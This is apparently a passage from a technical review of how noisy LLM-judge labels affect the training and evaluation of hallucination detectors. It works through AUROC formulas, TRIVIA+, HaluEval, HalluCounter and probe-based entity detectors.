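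Wrong labels shift the cut-off that the classifier should use. An answer with a true probability of 0.5 has a noisy probability of (1 − *m* + *f*)/2. For the judge with rates of 8.5% and 0.46%, this is 0.54, so the shift is negligible. But GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt flagged 117 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers and missed 2 of the 153 hallucinated ones. If those errors were class-conditional, the noisy probability would range from 0.80 for an answer that is certainly correct to 0.99 for one that is certainly hallucinated. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would flag every answer at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the right cut-off would be 0.89.

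Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that balanced accuracy avoids this problem. With clean labels, the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy is the base rate. Substituting the base rate for η(*x*) in the formula gives the share of answers that the judge marks as hallucinated. Thresholding the noisy probabilities at that share therefore gives the best classifier for balanced accuracy, and it requires neither error rate. For plain accuracy, the right threshold depends on the error rates unless *f* and *m* are equal, in which case it stays at 0.5. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that training can target balanced accuracy or AUROC without the noise rates, but that minimizing ordinary classification error requires those rates and the base rate of the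 test data.

Example-dependent noise can make the ranking itself wrong, because *f* now differs from answer to answer. With the two false-positive rates from the shortening experiment and no misses, an elaborate answer that is certainly correct has a noisy probability of 0.53. A bare answer reaches 0.53 only when its true chance of being hallucinated is 39%. A classifier that fits these labels will therefore rate the correct elaborate answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a bare answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, and more training data from the same judge will only reinforce that order.

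Some example-dependent patterns are less harmful. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that for one class of such noise, ranking remains learnable if the true probability follows a generalized linear model, rising with a weighted sum of the features. Nobody has shown that the noise from a judge's bias against elaboration belongs to that class.

### How far a measured AUROC falls

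The same labels do separate damage when they serve as the test. Let *a* be the share of wrong labels among the answers marked hallucinated, and *b* the share among those marked correct. AUROC compares random pairs with one answer from each group. Both labels are right with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the detector then orders the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC. Both are wrong with probability *ab*, and its success rate is then 1 minus its true AUROC. In the remaining pairs the two answers belong to the same true class, so the result is a coin toss. Adding these up gives the formula of Menon and colleagues:

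$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - 0.5)$$

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the judge has the error rates from Fujikawa and Sato's audit, a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 0.46%. Among 1,000 answers with a base rate of 50%, the judge flags on average about 498 of the 500 hallucinated answers and 42.5 of the 500 correct ones. The share of flagged answers that are correct, *a*, is then 42.5/540, or 7.9%, and the share of unflagged answers that are hallucinated, *b*, is 0.5%. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.916 × 0.40 = 0.87. At a base rate of 5%, the judge's false alarms outnumber its correct flags, so *a* rises to 62% and the measured AUROC falls to 0.5 + 0.381 × 0.40 = 0.65.

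| Base rate | Wrong among "hallucinated" (*a*) | Wrong among "correct" (*b*) | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.9% | 0.03% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.87 |
| 97% | 0.3% | 14.0% | 0.84 |

All three rows use the same detector and judge. The base rate affects AUROC measured on a judge's labels, but not AUROC measured on clean labels. The distortion comes mainly from the judge's false alarms when hallucinations are rare, and from its misses when correct answers are rare. If this judge's two error rates were swapped, the measured AUROC at a base rate of 97% would be 0.61.

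Under these conditions the better detector still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.65 and 0.61 at the 5% base rate, so telling them apart would take a much larger test set. This noise also makes training harder. Menon and colleagues prove a bound on a trained classifier's remaining error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 2.6 at the 5% base rate.

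### When judge and detector make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that, within each true class, the judge's errors are independent of the detector's score. For example, correct answers that the judge wrongly flags must have the same distribution of detector scores as other correct answers.

Suppose instead that the judge's false alarms are all long, elaborate answers, and that the detector scores such answers exactly as it scores hallucinations. The detector's true AUROC is still 0.90. It ranks a hallucination above one of these long correct answers only half the time, so to average 0.90 it must rank hallucinations above the other correct answers 94% of the time. The judge labels the long correct answers as hallucinations, and the detector ranks them above the other correct answers 94% of the time too. Ignoring the judge's few misses, the measured AUROC is therefore about 0.94. It stays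 there even at a base rate of 5%, where independent errors would have lowered it to 0.65.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors that are independent of a detector's score pull AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor for every detector. They also prove that errors correlated with the score raise or lower the detector's measured AUROC, depending on the direction of the correlation, and can change the ranking of detectors. They tested eight uncertainty measures on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labelling the answers. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the real detectors when labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when an LLM judge supplied the labels.

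Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges for that reason, and the judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers that four annotators each labelled. This was a weak test for length bias, though, because the prompt asked for a single brief sentence and the annotators were to accept extra detail unless it changed or contradicted the meaning. They also warn that a detector built on the same model as the judge is likely to share its errors.

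The risk is greater for a classifier trained on judge labels, since it learns whatever predicts them, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to mark long answers as hallucinated even when they are accurate, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same judge's labels will count those errors as correct.

Relabeling the texts with a second LLM is only a partial check on the labels. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scored two detectors on 224 texts, first against annotations from Claude Sonnet 4 and then against those from Claude Opus 4. AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for one detector and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the other. The labels evidently don't depend much on which of the two models made them, but two models from the same developer may make the same errors.

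### Four kinds of noise in one benchmark

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers by three language models to questions that came with a reference text. People labelled every sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence contradicts the text or goes beyond it. 35% of the answers are unfaithful. Most of the detectors tested on TRIVIA+ use the reference text, so they are not reference-free, but label errors affect their scores in the same way.

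The benchmark comes with four sets of deliberately noisy labels:

- **Judge:** an LLM judge labels the answers.
- **Dissenting worker:** one or more annotators' labels replace the final ones wherever they disagree.
- **Dissenting label:** individual disagreeing labels, drawn at random from all annotators, replace final ones.
- **Random flips:** the researchers reverse labels at random.

Chen and colleagues put the noise in all four sets at 15%, but about 25% of the judge's labels are wrong, since they match the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The noise in the first three sets depends on the example, because judges and annotators err more on hard cases.

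In the first experiment, the researchers scored the same detectors against each set of test labels. SelfCheckGPT draws three extra samples per question. The few-shot detector is the LLM judge with three examples added to its prompt, and the optimized detector uses a reworked version of that prompt. The fine-tuned detector is a Mistral-7B model trained on the clean labels. Each cell gives F1, then accuracy.

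| Detector | Human labels | Judge labels | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 / 0.757 | 0.763 / 0.747 | 0.678 / 0.710 | 0.644 / 0.692 | 0.611 / 0.578 |
| LLM judge | 0.694 / 0.749 | – | 0.680 / 0.724 | 0.651 / 0.707 | 0.609 / 0.664 |
| Few-shot | 0.692 / 0.738 | 0.929 / 0.930 | 0.682 / 0.716 | 0.636 / 0.684 | 0.613 / 0.656 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.670 / 0.718 | 0.912 / 0.913 | 0.664 / 0.699 | 0.622 / 0.670 | 0.607 / 0.648 |
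| Fine-tuned | 0.663 / 0.727 | 0.708 / 0.685 | 0.664 / 0.716 | 0.612 / 0.665 | 0.620 / 0.605 |

The few-shot detector matches the human labels on 74% of answers and the judge's on 93%, but the second figure mostly reflects agreement with itself. Given the judge's precision (0.60) and recall (0.82), each of the four detectors would match the judge's labels about 62% of the time if their errors were independent of the judge's. They actually match 69% to 93% of the time, so even the fine-tuned model, which never saw the judge's labels, makes many of the same mistakes. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is lower against the judge's labels than against the human ones, but its F1 is higher (0.708 instead of 0.663). The judge marks about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% for the human annotators, and a higher base rate tends to raise F1 by itself.

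When 15% of labels are flipped at random, a detector with accuracy *A* should score 0.15 + 0.7*A*. This gives 0.67, 0.67 and 0.65 for the three prompted detectors, and their measured scores are within about a point of these values. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model fall further, probably because the researchers chose their thresholds to maximize F1 on the test labels, and noisy labels change which thresholds are chosen.

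Disagreements among annotators lower accuracy less than random flips at the same rate. Accuracy drops by 1 to 5 points with the dissenting-worker labels and 4 to 7 with the dissenting labels, against 7 to 18 with random flips. Chen and colleagues suggest that human errors fall on borderline answers, which the detectors also get wrong, whereas random flips mislabel easy answers that the detectors had right. This makes the score higher than it is with random flips, but the labels are no better. The clean labels are also imperfect. A single annotator was about 77% accurate after training, and three-way agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of only 0.46.

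### Noisy labels in training

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues put the noise in the training labels and tested on the human ones.

| Training labels | Few-shot | Optimized prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 / 0.738 | 0.670 / 0.718 | 0.663 / 0.727 |
| Judge | – | – | 0.643 / 0.701 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.692 / 0.744 | 0.675 / 0.729 | 0.638 / 0.698 |
| Dissenting label | 0.685 / 0.730 | 0.675 / 0.718 | 0.632 / 0.684 |
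| Random flips | 0.687 / 0.733 | 0.656 / 0.698 | 0.631 / 0.732 |

The few-shot detector uses only three labelled examples, so wrong labels can do it little harm. The fine-tuned model learns from the whole training set, and its F1 falls by 2 to 3 points under every kind of noise, which is a small drop given that between 15% and 25% of the labels are wrong. The table reports a single figure per condition, and with 645 test answers, an accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

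The paper's introduction states that example-dependent noise significantly hinders detection, unlike random noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section. Accuracy partly supports the introduction, because it falls by 3 to 4 points under the three example-dependent schemes and does not fall under random noise.

This experiment also leaves out one of the two harms described above. The researchers picked the fine-tuned model's threshold on the clean test labels, which corrected any shift that the noise caused before scoring. Someone with only judge labels would have to set the threshold on those labels, so any such shift would remain uncorrected.

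### Labels known by construction

Researchers can avoid using a judge by prompting a model to write false answers and labeling them as hallucinated. HaluEval, a widely used dataset, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of detector on HaluEval and on two sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. The untrained LLM judge had the best result of any method on TRIVIA+, at 69.4%. Differences in base rate can't explain the gap between datasets, since AUROC, which doesn't depend on base rate, also fell from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+.

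Fine-tuning beat the judge by 17 points of F1 on HaluEval but lost to it by 3 on TRIVIA+. If the fine-tuned model had become that good at checking facts, it should have kept some of its lead. More likely, it learned to recognize how GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong. In a plot of the texts' numerical representations, HaluEval's hallucinations are separate from its correct answers, while natural hallucinations overlap with correct answers.

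Such labels can also be wrong, because a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and an answer meant to be correct may contain an accidental error. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in code, began with about 40,000 pairs of correct and false completions. Claude Sonnet wrote the false ones, but some of them were valid code. Four LLM judges were scored on whether they accepted the correct completion and rejected the false one, so a judge that rightly accepted valid code labeled as false was marked wrong. On package imports, every judge scored below 56% of pairs.

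*Delulu* treats these early figures as a lower bound on the judges' ability, which is correct if the label errors are independent of the judges' own. But a model might label a real package as invented because it lacks knowledge of that package, and a judge with the same gap would be scored as correct for agreeing. The benchmark's final labels are based on running the code, which is a decisive check for programs, but most prose answers have no equivalent test.

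### A detector that noise does not touch

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the rest of the evidence in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They reversed up to half of the labels used to calibrate their detector, repeating each noise level 30 times over 80 combinations of model and dataset, and the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6530. They conclude that calibrating the method on an LLM judge's labels causes no loss.

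The detector works from the entropy at each token of an answer. Calibration collects the token entropies of all answers labelled correct and builds a curve *F*, where *F*(*h*) is the share of those entropies at or below *h*. A new answer with mean entropy *h̄* and maximum entropy *h*ₘₐₓ gets the score

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

Here the labels only decide which answers contribute to the curve, and any such curve rises with entropy. If the score used the mean alone, replacing one rising curve with another would not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the answers. Because the score uses both the mean and the maximum, a different curve can change the order, but only by changing how the two trade off against each other. The curve changes little in any case, because the entropies of correct and hallucinated answers overlap heavily.

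A comparison by Villani and colleagues confirms that the labels contribute almost nothing to the detector. A version that builds its curve from all answers, without any labels, also has a median AUROC of 0.6531, and it beat the labelled version in 79% of head-to-head comparisons, though by tiny margins. Reversing half the labels at random removes all the information in them, so a method that performs just as well afterwards wasn't using that information. This result is useful to anyone who wants this particular detector, but it has no bearing on a classifier that learns its decision rule from labels.

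The experiment also did not change the test labels, which came from an LLM judge. The AUROC of 0.65 therefore measures agreement with that judge, on the same answers used to produce the calibration curve. The true AUROC would be higher if the judge's errors were independent of the classifier's, but could be lower if the two shared errors.

### Methods for learning from noisy labels

Some remedies for class-conditional noise are supported by proofs. Researchers can train the classifier to optimize AUROC or balanced accuracy directly, or use a symmetric loss, whose penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. They can also estimate the noise rates and adjust the threshold to match. Menon and colleagues show that the noisy data alone are enough to estimate these rates if some answers are certainly correct and others certainly hallucinated. The lowest noisy probability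 is then *f* and the highest is 1 − *m*, so for the judge in the worked example the classifier's outputs would range from 0.085 to 0.995.

The condition is hard to meet when the classifier relies only on indirect signs such as disagreement between samples. A model can repeat a false answer in every sample, so even complete agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct. The classifier's lowest output would then reflect undetectable hallucinations as well as the judge's false alarms, and the estimate of *f* would be too high.

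Methods designed to handle label noise have a poor record when the noise depends on the example. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, which found that the language model BERT coped well with random errors in text classification but was vulnerable to errors from automatic labelling. Noise-handling methods did not always help with those errors, and some made the classifier worse. Chen and colleagues found no earlier study of how such errors affect hallucination detectors, and they measured the damage in their own experiments but did not test any of these methods. There is stronger evidence for using a labelling prompt that states the intended rule, which removed most of GPT-5-mini's false alarms on Mistral-7B's answers.

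## How judge-trained classifiers score on human-annotated tests

Urlana and colleagues trained HalluCounter's classifiers on two sets of labels, one from an LLM judge and one from string matching, and scored both versions on answers that people had annotated. The judge's labels matched human labels far more often than the string-matching labels did, so the comparison shows how much label errors hurt a detector's performance.

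### The questions and the answers

Half of the project uses clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy*, with 24,665 questions for training and 2,741 for testing. The questions cover six domains, including sports, geography and language. Many are indirect, such as one that asks for the word that completes "an oldie but", where the gold answer is "Goodie".

The other half combines four question sets from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with 50,695 training questions. About three quarters are mathematics questions (32,980 from MathQA and 4,956 from MathQSA), and the rest are 12,102 science questions from SciQ and 657 general-knowledge questions. The published Kaggle scores are unweighted averages over the four sets, however, so the general-knowledge set counts as much as MathQA.

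Six open models wrote the answers: TinyLlama-1.1B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. Each question got ten answers from the same prompt, which asked for the answer and no extra information. The researchers cut every answer off at 32 tokens, which is plenty for a quiz clue but leaves little room to work through a mathematics problem. The training sets hold about 247,000 Jeopardy answers and 507,000 Kaggle answers.

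### The judge's rule and the pilot

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It was prompted to return 0 if the gold answer or a variation of it was present, "even partially, and the essence of correctness is captured", and 1 if that answer was completely absent or contradicted.

This rule is more lenient than either of the two that Valjakka and colleagues compared. For the question about the 1948 Winter Olympics, "Switzerland, in Geneva" contains the gold answer, so the prompt calls for a 0 despite the false addition. The rule therefore avoids other judges' false alarms on elaborate answers, but it misses some false details. Refusals get a 1 because they don't contain the gold answer. One clue is only the line "I didn't kill my wife!", and its gold answer is the film *The Fugitive*. A model refused ten times to comment on criminal matters, and all ten refusals count as hallucinations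 under this rule.

String matching, which the researchers call exact match, marks every answer that doesn't match the gold answer as hallucinated, including correct paraphrases.

To choose between the methods, three annotators labelled 500 answers.

| Label source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| String matching | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% |

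The three judges differ by one or two answers out of 500, so the researchers reasonably picked Qwen2.5-32B, which needs less compute and has open weights. But they published only the agreement rates, so readers can't tell whether most of Qwen's 53 errors were false alarms or misses. The pilot also pools all 500 answers, although a judge may be more accurate at matching names than mathematical expressions.

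### Turning ten answers into six numbers

The classifiers normally take averaged NLI scores as input, rather than the answers themselves. These include the contradiction score from the Olympics example and matching averages for entailment and neutrality. The NLI model is DeBERTa-v3-large.

One of the published error cases illustrates these averages. The question is which machine can send and receive letters or photos over a telephone line, and the gold answer is "A fax". In ten tries, the model answered "modem" eight times and "fax machine" twice. Suppose the NLI model gives an entailment score of 1 to two answers that name the same device and a contradiction score of 1 to two that don't. Each "modem" then agrees with seven of the nine other answers, so its average entailment is 0.78 and its average contradiction is 0.22. Each "fax machine" agrees with one of the nine, so its average entailment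 is 0.11 and its average contradiction is 0.89. The average neutral score is zero for every answer.

These averages are the three answer–answer scores. The NLI model also compares each answer with the question, which adds three question–answer scores intended to show whether the answer is relevant. Ten answers require 10 comparisons with the question and 90 between answers, counting both directions. Urlana and colleagues acknowledge that their method is computationally heavy and warn that the NLI model tends to give longer texts high entailment scores regardless of content.

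They trained classifiers on different combinations of inputs: only the question–answer scores, only the answer–answer scores, only the contradiction scores, the entailment and contradiction scores, all six scores, and all six scores plus the text of the question and answer.

The paper uses two types of classifier. The tree-based one, which the paper calls "statistical", combines several decision-tree methods and takes the scores as numbers. The other is a fine-tuned BERT, a small, older language model. Because BERT takes text as input, the researchers wrote the scores into a fixed sentence that gives the name and value of each. Only the version with all the inputs also includes the question and answer.

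The classifier labels each of the ten answers 1 or 0, and HalluCounter takes the majority label as its verdict on the question, counting a tie as hallucinated. It then recommends one answer. If the verdict is "not hallucinated", it picks the answer with the highest entailment, weighting agreement with the other answers 0.7 and agreement with the question 0.3. In the fax example, it wrongly returned "Modem" as a sound answer. In another example, a model asked for the innermost layer of the sun correctly answered "the core" ten times in slightly different words, but HalluCounter marked the question as hallucinated.

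### Ninety per cent confidence

The abstract reports "over 90% average confidence in hallucination detection", where confidence is the share of the ten predictions that agree with the majority. If the classifier marks six answers as hallucinated and four as correct, the confidence is 0.6. The formula doesn't use labels, so the score doesn't measure accuracy, and a classifier that always made the same prediction would score 100%.

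On Llama-3-70B's Jeopardy answers, average confidence was 100%, while the best classifier's AUROC was 0.78. On the human-annotated questions, confidence with ten answers was 82% for Jeopardy and 84% for Kaggle.

### Scores against human labels

The human test set has 1,956 questions, 956 from Jeopardy and 1,000 from Kaggle, with ten answers each. Several models generated the 19,560 answers, and three annotators labelled them with the gold answers in view. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.83, compared with 0.46 for TRIVIA+ and 0.59 for AuthenHallu. Agreement was probably higher because short answers are easy to check against a gold answer.

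The human-annotated test mixes answers from all six models, so it is closest to the judge-labelled test that also mixes them. The table gives the AUROC of judge-trained classifiers on both tests.

| Judge-trained classifier | Jeopardy, judge labels | Jeopardy, human labels | Kaggle, judge labels | Kaggle, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, entailment and contradiction | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
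| Trees, all six scores | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BERT, all six scores | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BERT, six scores and text | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The tree-based classifiers score about as well on human labels as on the judge's labels, with scores 0.01 higher on Jeopardy and 0.03 lower on Kaggle. This is good evidence that a detector trained on a judge's labels can learn real signs of hallucination, at least for short factual answers.

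BERT without the text drops to exactly 0.50 on both human-annotated tests, the score it would get by giving every example the same output. A slight loss of accuracy from imperfect training labels wouldn't explain this drop, and the cause needs separate discussion.

BERT with the text loses 0.08 on Jeopardy and 0.07 on Kaggle. It may have learned some of the judge's labeling patterns from the wording, which the tree models don't receive as input. But the two tests contain different questions, and the mix of models may differ too, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone. A direct check would have Qwen2.5-32B label the 19,560 human-annotated answers, then score every classifier against both sets of labels. This would take little work because the gold answers are available, but the published results don't include it.

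The drop changes which classifier looks best. BERT with the text beats the trees by 0.07 on the judge-labelled Jeopardy test but trails them by 0.02 on the human-labelled one. Urlana and colleagues recommend BERT with all the inputs as a starting point for new datasets, citing its performance on multiple test sets. But nearly all of those sets are machine-labelled, and the trees score higher on the human-labelled quiz questions.

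On Kaggle, BERT with the text stays ahead, but only because of the mathematics. The AUROCs against human labels, for judge-trained classifiers, are:

| Question set | Trees, all six scores | BERT, six scores and text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MathQA | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| MathQSA | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Reading the text made no difference on science questions and hurt performance on general knowledge questions. The models got nearly all of the mathematics questions wrong, so the mathematics figures are based on few correct answers.

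### Twenty points of agreement for 0.02 of AUROC

In the pilot, the judge's labels agreed with human labels 20 percentage points more often than string-matching labels did. The next table compares the AUROCs, on the human-annotated test set, of classifiers that differ only in which of these two methods labeled their training data.

| Classifier | Jeopardy, trained on exact match | Jeopardy, trained on judge | Kaggle, trained on exact match | Kaggle, trained on judge |
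|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, entailment and contradiction | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Trees, all six scores | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BERT, all six scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BERT, six scores and text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The trees gained about 0.02 on each dataset, and BERT gained nothing. The gain may be real, since the version with entailment and contradiction improved in five of the six Jeopardy domains and three of the four Kaggle sets, but it is close to the smallest difference the test can detect. With 956 independent answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.84 would have a standard error of about 0.013. The Jeopardy test has ten times as many answers, but ten answers to the same question are far from independent. Scoring both versions on the same answers makes the comparison somewhat more precise, though the paper gives no confidence intervals.

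The small gain fits the theory of class-conditional noise, in which wrong labels move the threshold but don't change the ranking. String matching produces wrong labels mainly because of wording. The trees use only a handful of agreement scores, so within each class those errors may be nearly random with respect to the scores.

That explanation works less well for BERT with the text, which receives the answer's wording as input and could learn to penalize paraphrases as string matching does. If so, the harm isn't visible in its AUROC. The pilot also pooled its 500 answers across datasets, so the labels may not have differed by 20 points on each one.

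The choice of labels did affect BERT's decisions on Jeopardy. With the text included, BERT had an F1 of 0.73 when trained on exact-match labels and 0.64 when trained on the judge's labels, although its AUROC was 0.82 in both cases. The two versions rank answers about equally well but separate hallucinated answers from correct ones at different points. At the default cut-off, the judge's labels give a worse result despite being more accurate. Choosing a new cut-off on a small human-labelled sample would probably recover the difference.

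None of these runs used human labels for training, so they can't show how much the judge's remaining errors lowered the scores. Chen and colleagues did make that comparison on TRIVIA+, where training on a judge's labels instead of human ones lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 by only 2 points. Their detector uses a reference text, so the result may not apply to one that relies on disagreement between answers. In both cases, though, replacing a mediocre source of training labels with a better one improved the detectors only slightly.

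### Where the signal comes from

Urlana and colleagues conclude that consistency among a model's answers isn't enough to detect hallucinations, and that their method does better because it compares the answers with the question. The results for judge-trained trees on the human-annotated tests give that claim limited support.

| Inputs to the trees | Jeopardy | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Question–answer scores only | 0.63 | 0.51 |
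| Contradictions only | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Answer–answer scores only | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| All six scores | 0.84 | 0.70 |

On Kaggle, the question–answer scores are useless alone. Combining them with the other scores adds 0.04 on Kaggle and 0.01 on Jeopardy. Nearly all the signal comes from agreement among the answers, which is the idea behind SelfCheckGPT.

Contradiction scores alone reach 0.71 on Jeopardy, and adding entailment scores raises that to 0.84. Entailment probably helps this much because the answers are bare names. An NLI model trained on full sentences may not label "Norway" and "Austria" as contradictory, but it can still detect that two answers are the same.

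Adding each answer's token and punctuation counts to the trees that used all six scores raised their result from 0.84 to 0.85 on Jeopardy and from 0.70 to 0.74 on Kaggle. Length can be a misleading feature because many automatic labels are biased against long answers. Here people labelled the test, so the improvement suggests that an answer's form carries some information about whether it is right. The same cue may not work with other models or a different length limit.

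On the judge-labelled tests that mix all six models, AUROC was the same to within 0.01 whether the researchers sampled three, five or ten answers. Using three instead of ten would save most of the sampling compute.

### A mixed test is easier than a single model

The human test contains answers from several models, and this probably makes the scores look better than a user of one model should expect. The judge-labelled tests show why. For trees that use entailment and contradiction, the AUROCs on Jeopardy are:

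| Model that wrote the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.60 |
| All six mixed | 0.83 |

The six separate scores average 0.75, but the mixed test gives 0.83. For Kaggle, the average is 0.65 and the mixed score is 0.72. A mixed test often compares a weak model's wrong answers with a strong model's right ones. TinyLlama's answers are usually wrong and rarely repeat, so a detector can get many of these pairs right by identifying which answers come from an erratic model. This doesn't help someone who runs only one model and wants to know which of its answers to distrust.

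The trees' lowest score on Jeopardy is a poor 0.60, on responses from the largest and strongest of the six generators. Reading the text helps there, as BERT with all its inputs reaches 0.78. On Kaggle, the score is highest for that same generator, at 0.78, and lowest for Mistral-7B, at 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A single figure for HalluCounter is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a particular model. Breaking down the results on human labels by model could settle this, but the published tables don't include that breakdown.

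### Trained classifiers beside untrained methods

Urlana and colleagues report that HalluCounter beats SelfCheckGPT by an average of 10% and InterrogateLLM by 21%. InterrogateLLM reconstructs questions from a model's answer and flags the answer if they differ too much from the original question.

Those margins match the differences in F1. AUROC gives a different picture.

| Method | Jeopardy F1 | Jeopardy AUROC | Kaggle F1 | Kaggle AUROC |
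|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.427 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
| HalluCounter | 0.743 | 0.82 | 0.782 | 0.76 |

HalluCounter's lead over SelfCheckGPT shrinks to about 0.01, and InterrogateLLM is well ahead on Kaggle. InterrogateLLM was tested on its own set of answers, generated with Llama-3-8B, which may have been easier or harder to classify than the set used for the other methods. Its low F1 on Jeopardy despite a good AUROC suggests a poorly chosen threshold. The researchers used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.91 for InterrogateLLM, whereas HalluCounter learned its decision rule from the same kind of data as the test set.

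So the large set of judge labels seems to have improved HalluCounter's cut-off more than its ranking. A few hundred labelled answers might have given the other two methods a better cut-off too. HalluCounter does have a practical advantage, because this version of SelfCheckGPT had to prompt a 32-billion-parameter model for every check.

The published paper also gives accuracies on HaluEval's machine-written hallucinations: 0.70 for summaries, 0.78 for question answering and 0.93 for dialogue. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.61, 0.57 and 0.69 on the same tasks. An earlier draft by Urlana and colleagues lists two results per task, labelled Jeopardy and Kaggle, and the published table keeps the higher of each pair. Choosing the better classifier after seeing the test results inflates the reported accuracy, particularly on summaries, where the other classifier scored 0.60.

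### Hallucinated names and dates, labelled by Claude

Other detectors trained on machine labels have much higher published scores than HalluCounter, but machines labelled their tests as well.

| Detector | Who labelled the training data | Who labelled the test |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | Qwen2.5-32B with the gold answer, or string matching | Three human annotators |
| Entity detector (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search |
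| CHECK (2025) | Llama-3.3-70B with a clinical-trials database | The same judge and database |
| Token-level detector (2026) | Four language models, combined by weight | GPT-5 and o3 |

The entity detector from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* looks for invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers while the model is still writing them. A small classifier, called a probe, uses the model's hidden state at each token to estimate the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

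Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the long answers. It picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated, so some real but obscure facts will be labeled hallucinated because the search found nothing.

For the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 samples. The best version of the probe, which also adjusts the model's weights slightly, reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90 on long factual answers, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. With false alarms on 10% of supported entities, the probes caught about 70% of hallucinated ones, which the researchers consider too low for production use.

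Humans were involved only in checking Claude's labels. A human annotator searched for evidence on 50 entities without seeing those labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 71% to 92%.

A second check used errors whose location was known. The researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, then insert 904 false details into 100 texts. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered passages. It correctly labelled every inserted error it selected for checking, and the 175 it missed were all details it never selected.

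That pattern matters for the test scores because the test includes only the entities that Claude selected. An error that Claude misses doesn't affect the probe's score. The probe therefore detected 70% of the errors Claude identified, and its detection rate for all errors could be lower. Relabelling with Claude Opus 4 barely changed the AUROC, but it may not reveal such omissions. The researchers think natural hallucinations are probably harder to verify than these inserted ones.

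The short-answer test has a different weakness because it leaves out many of the hardest cases. For each TriviaQA question, an LLM judge compared five sampled answers with the gold answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the judge marked all five right or all five wrong. This filter makes the labels more reliable, since one error by the judge is enough to exclude a question, but it also removes the questions that the model answered inconsistently. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on the questions that remained.

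Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. Cheap labels from trivia questions therefore can't fully replace expensive labels on long text, even if every trivia label is right.

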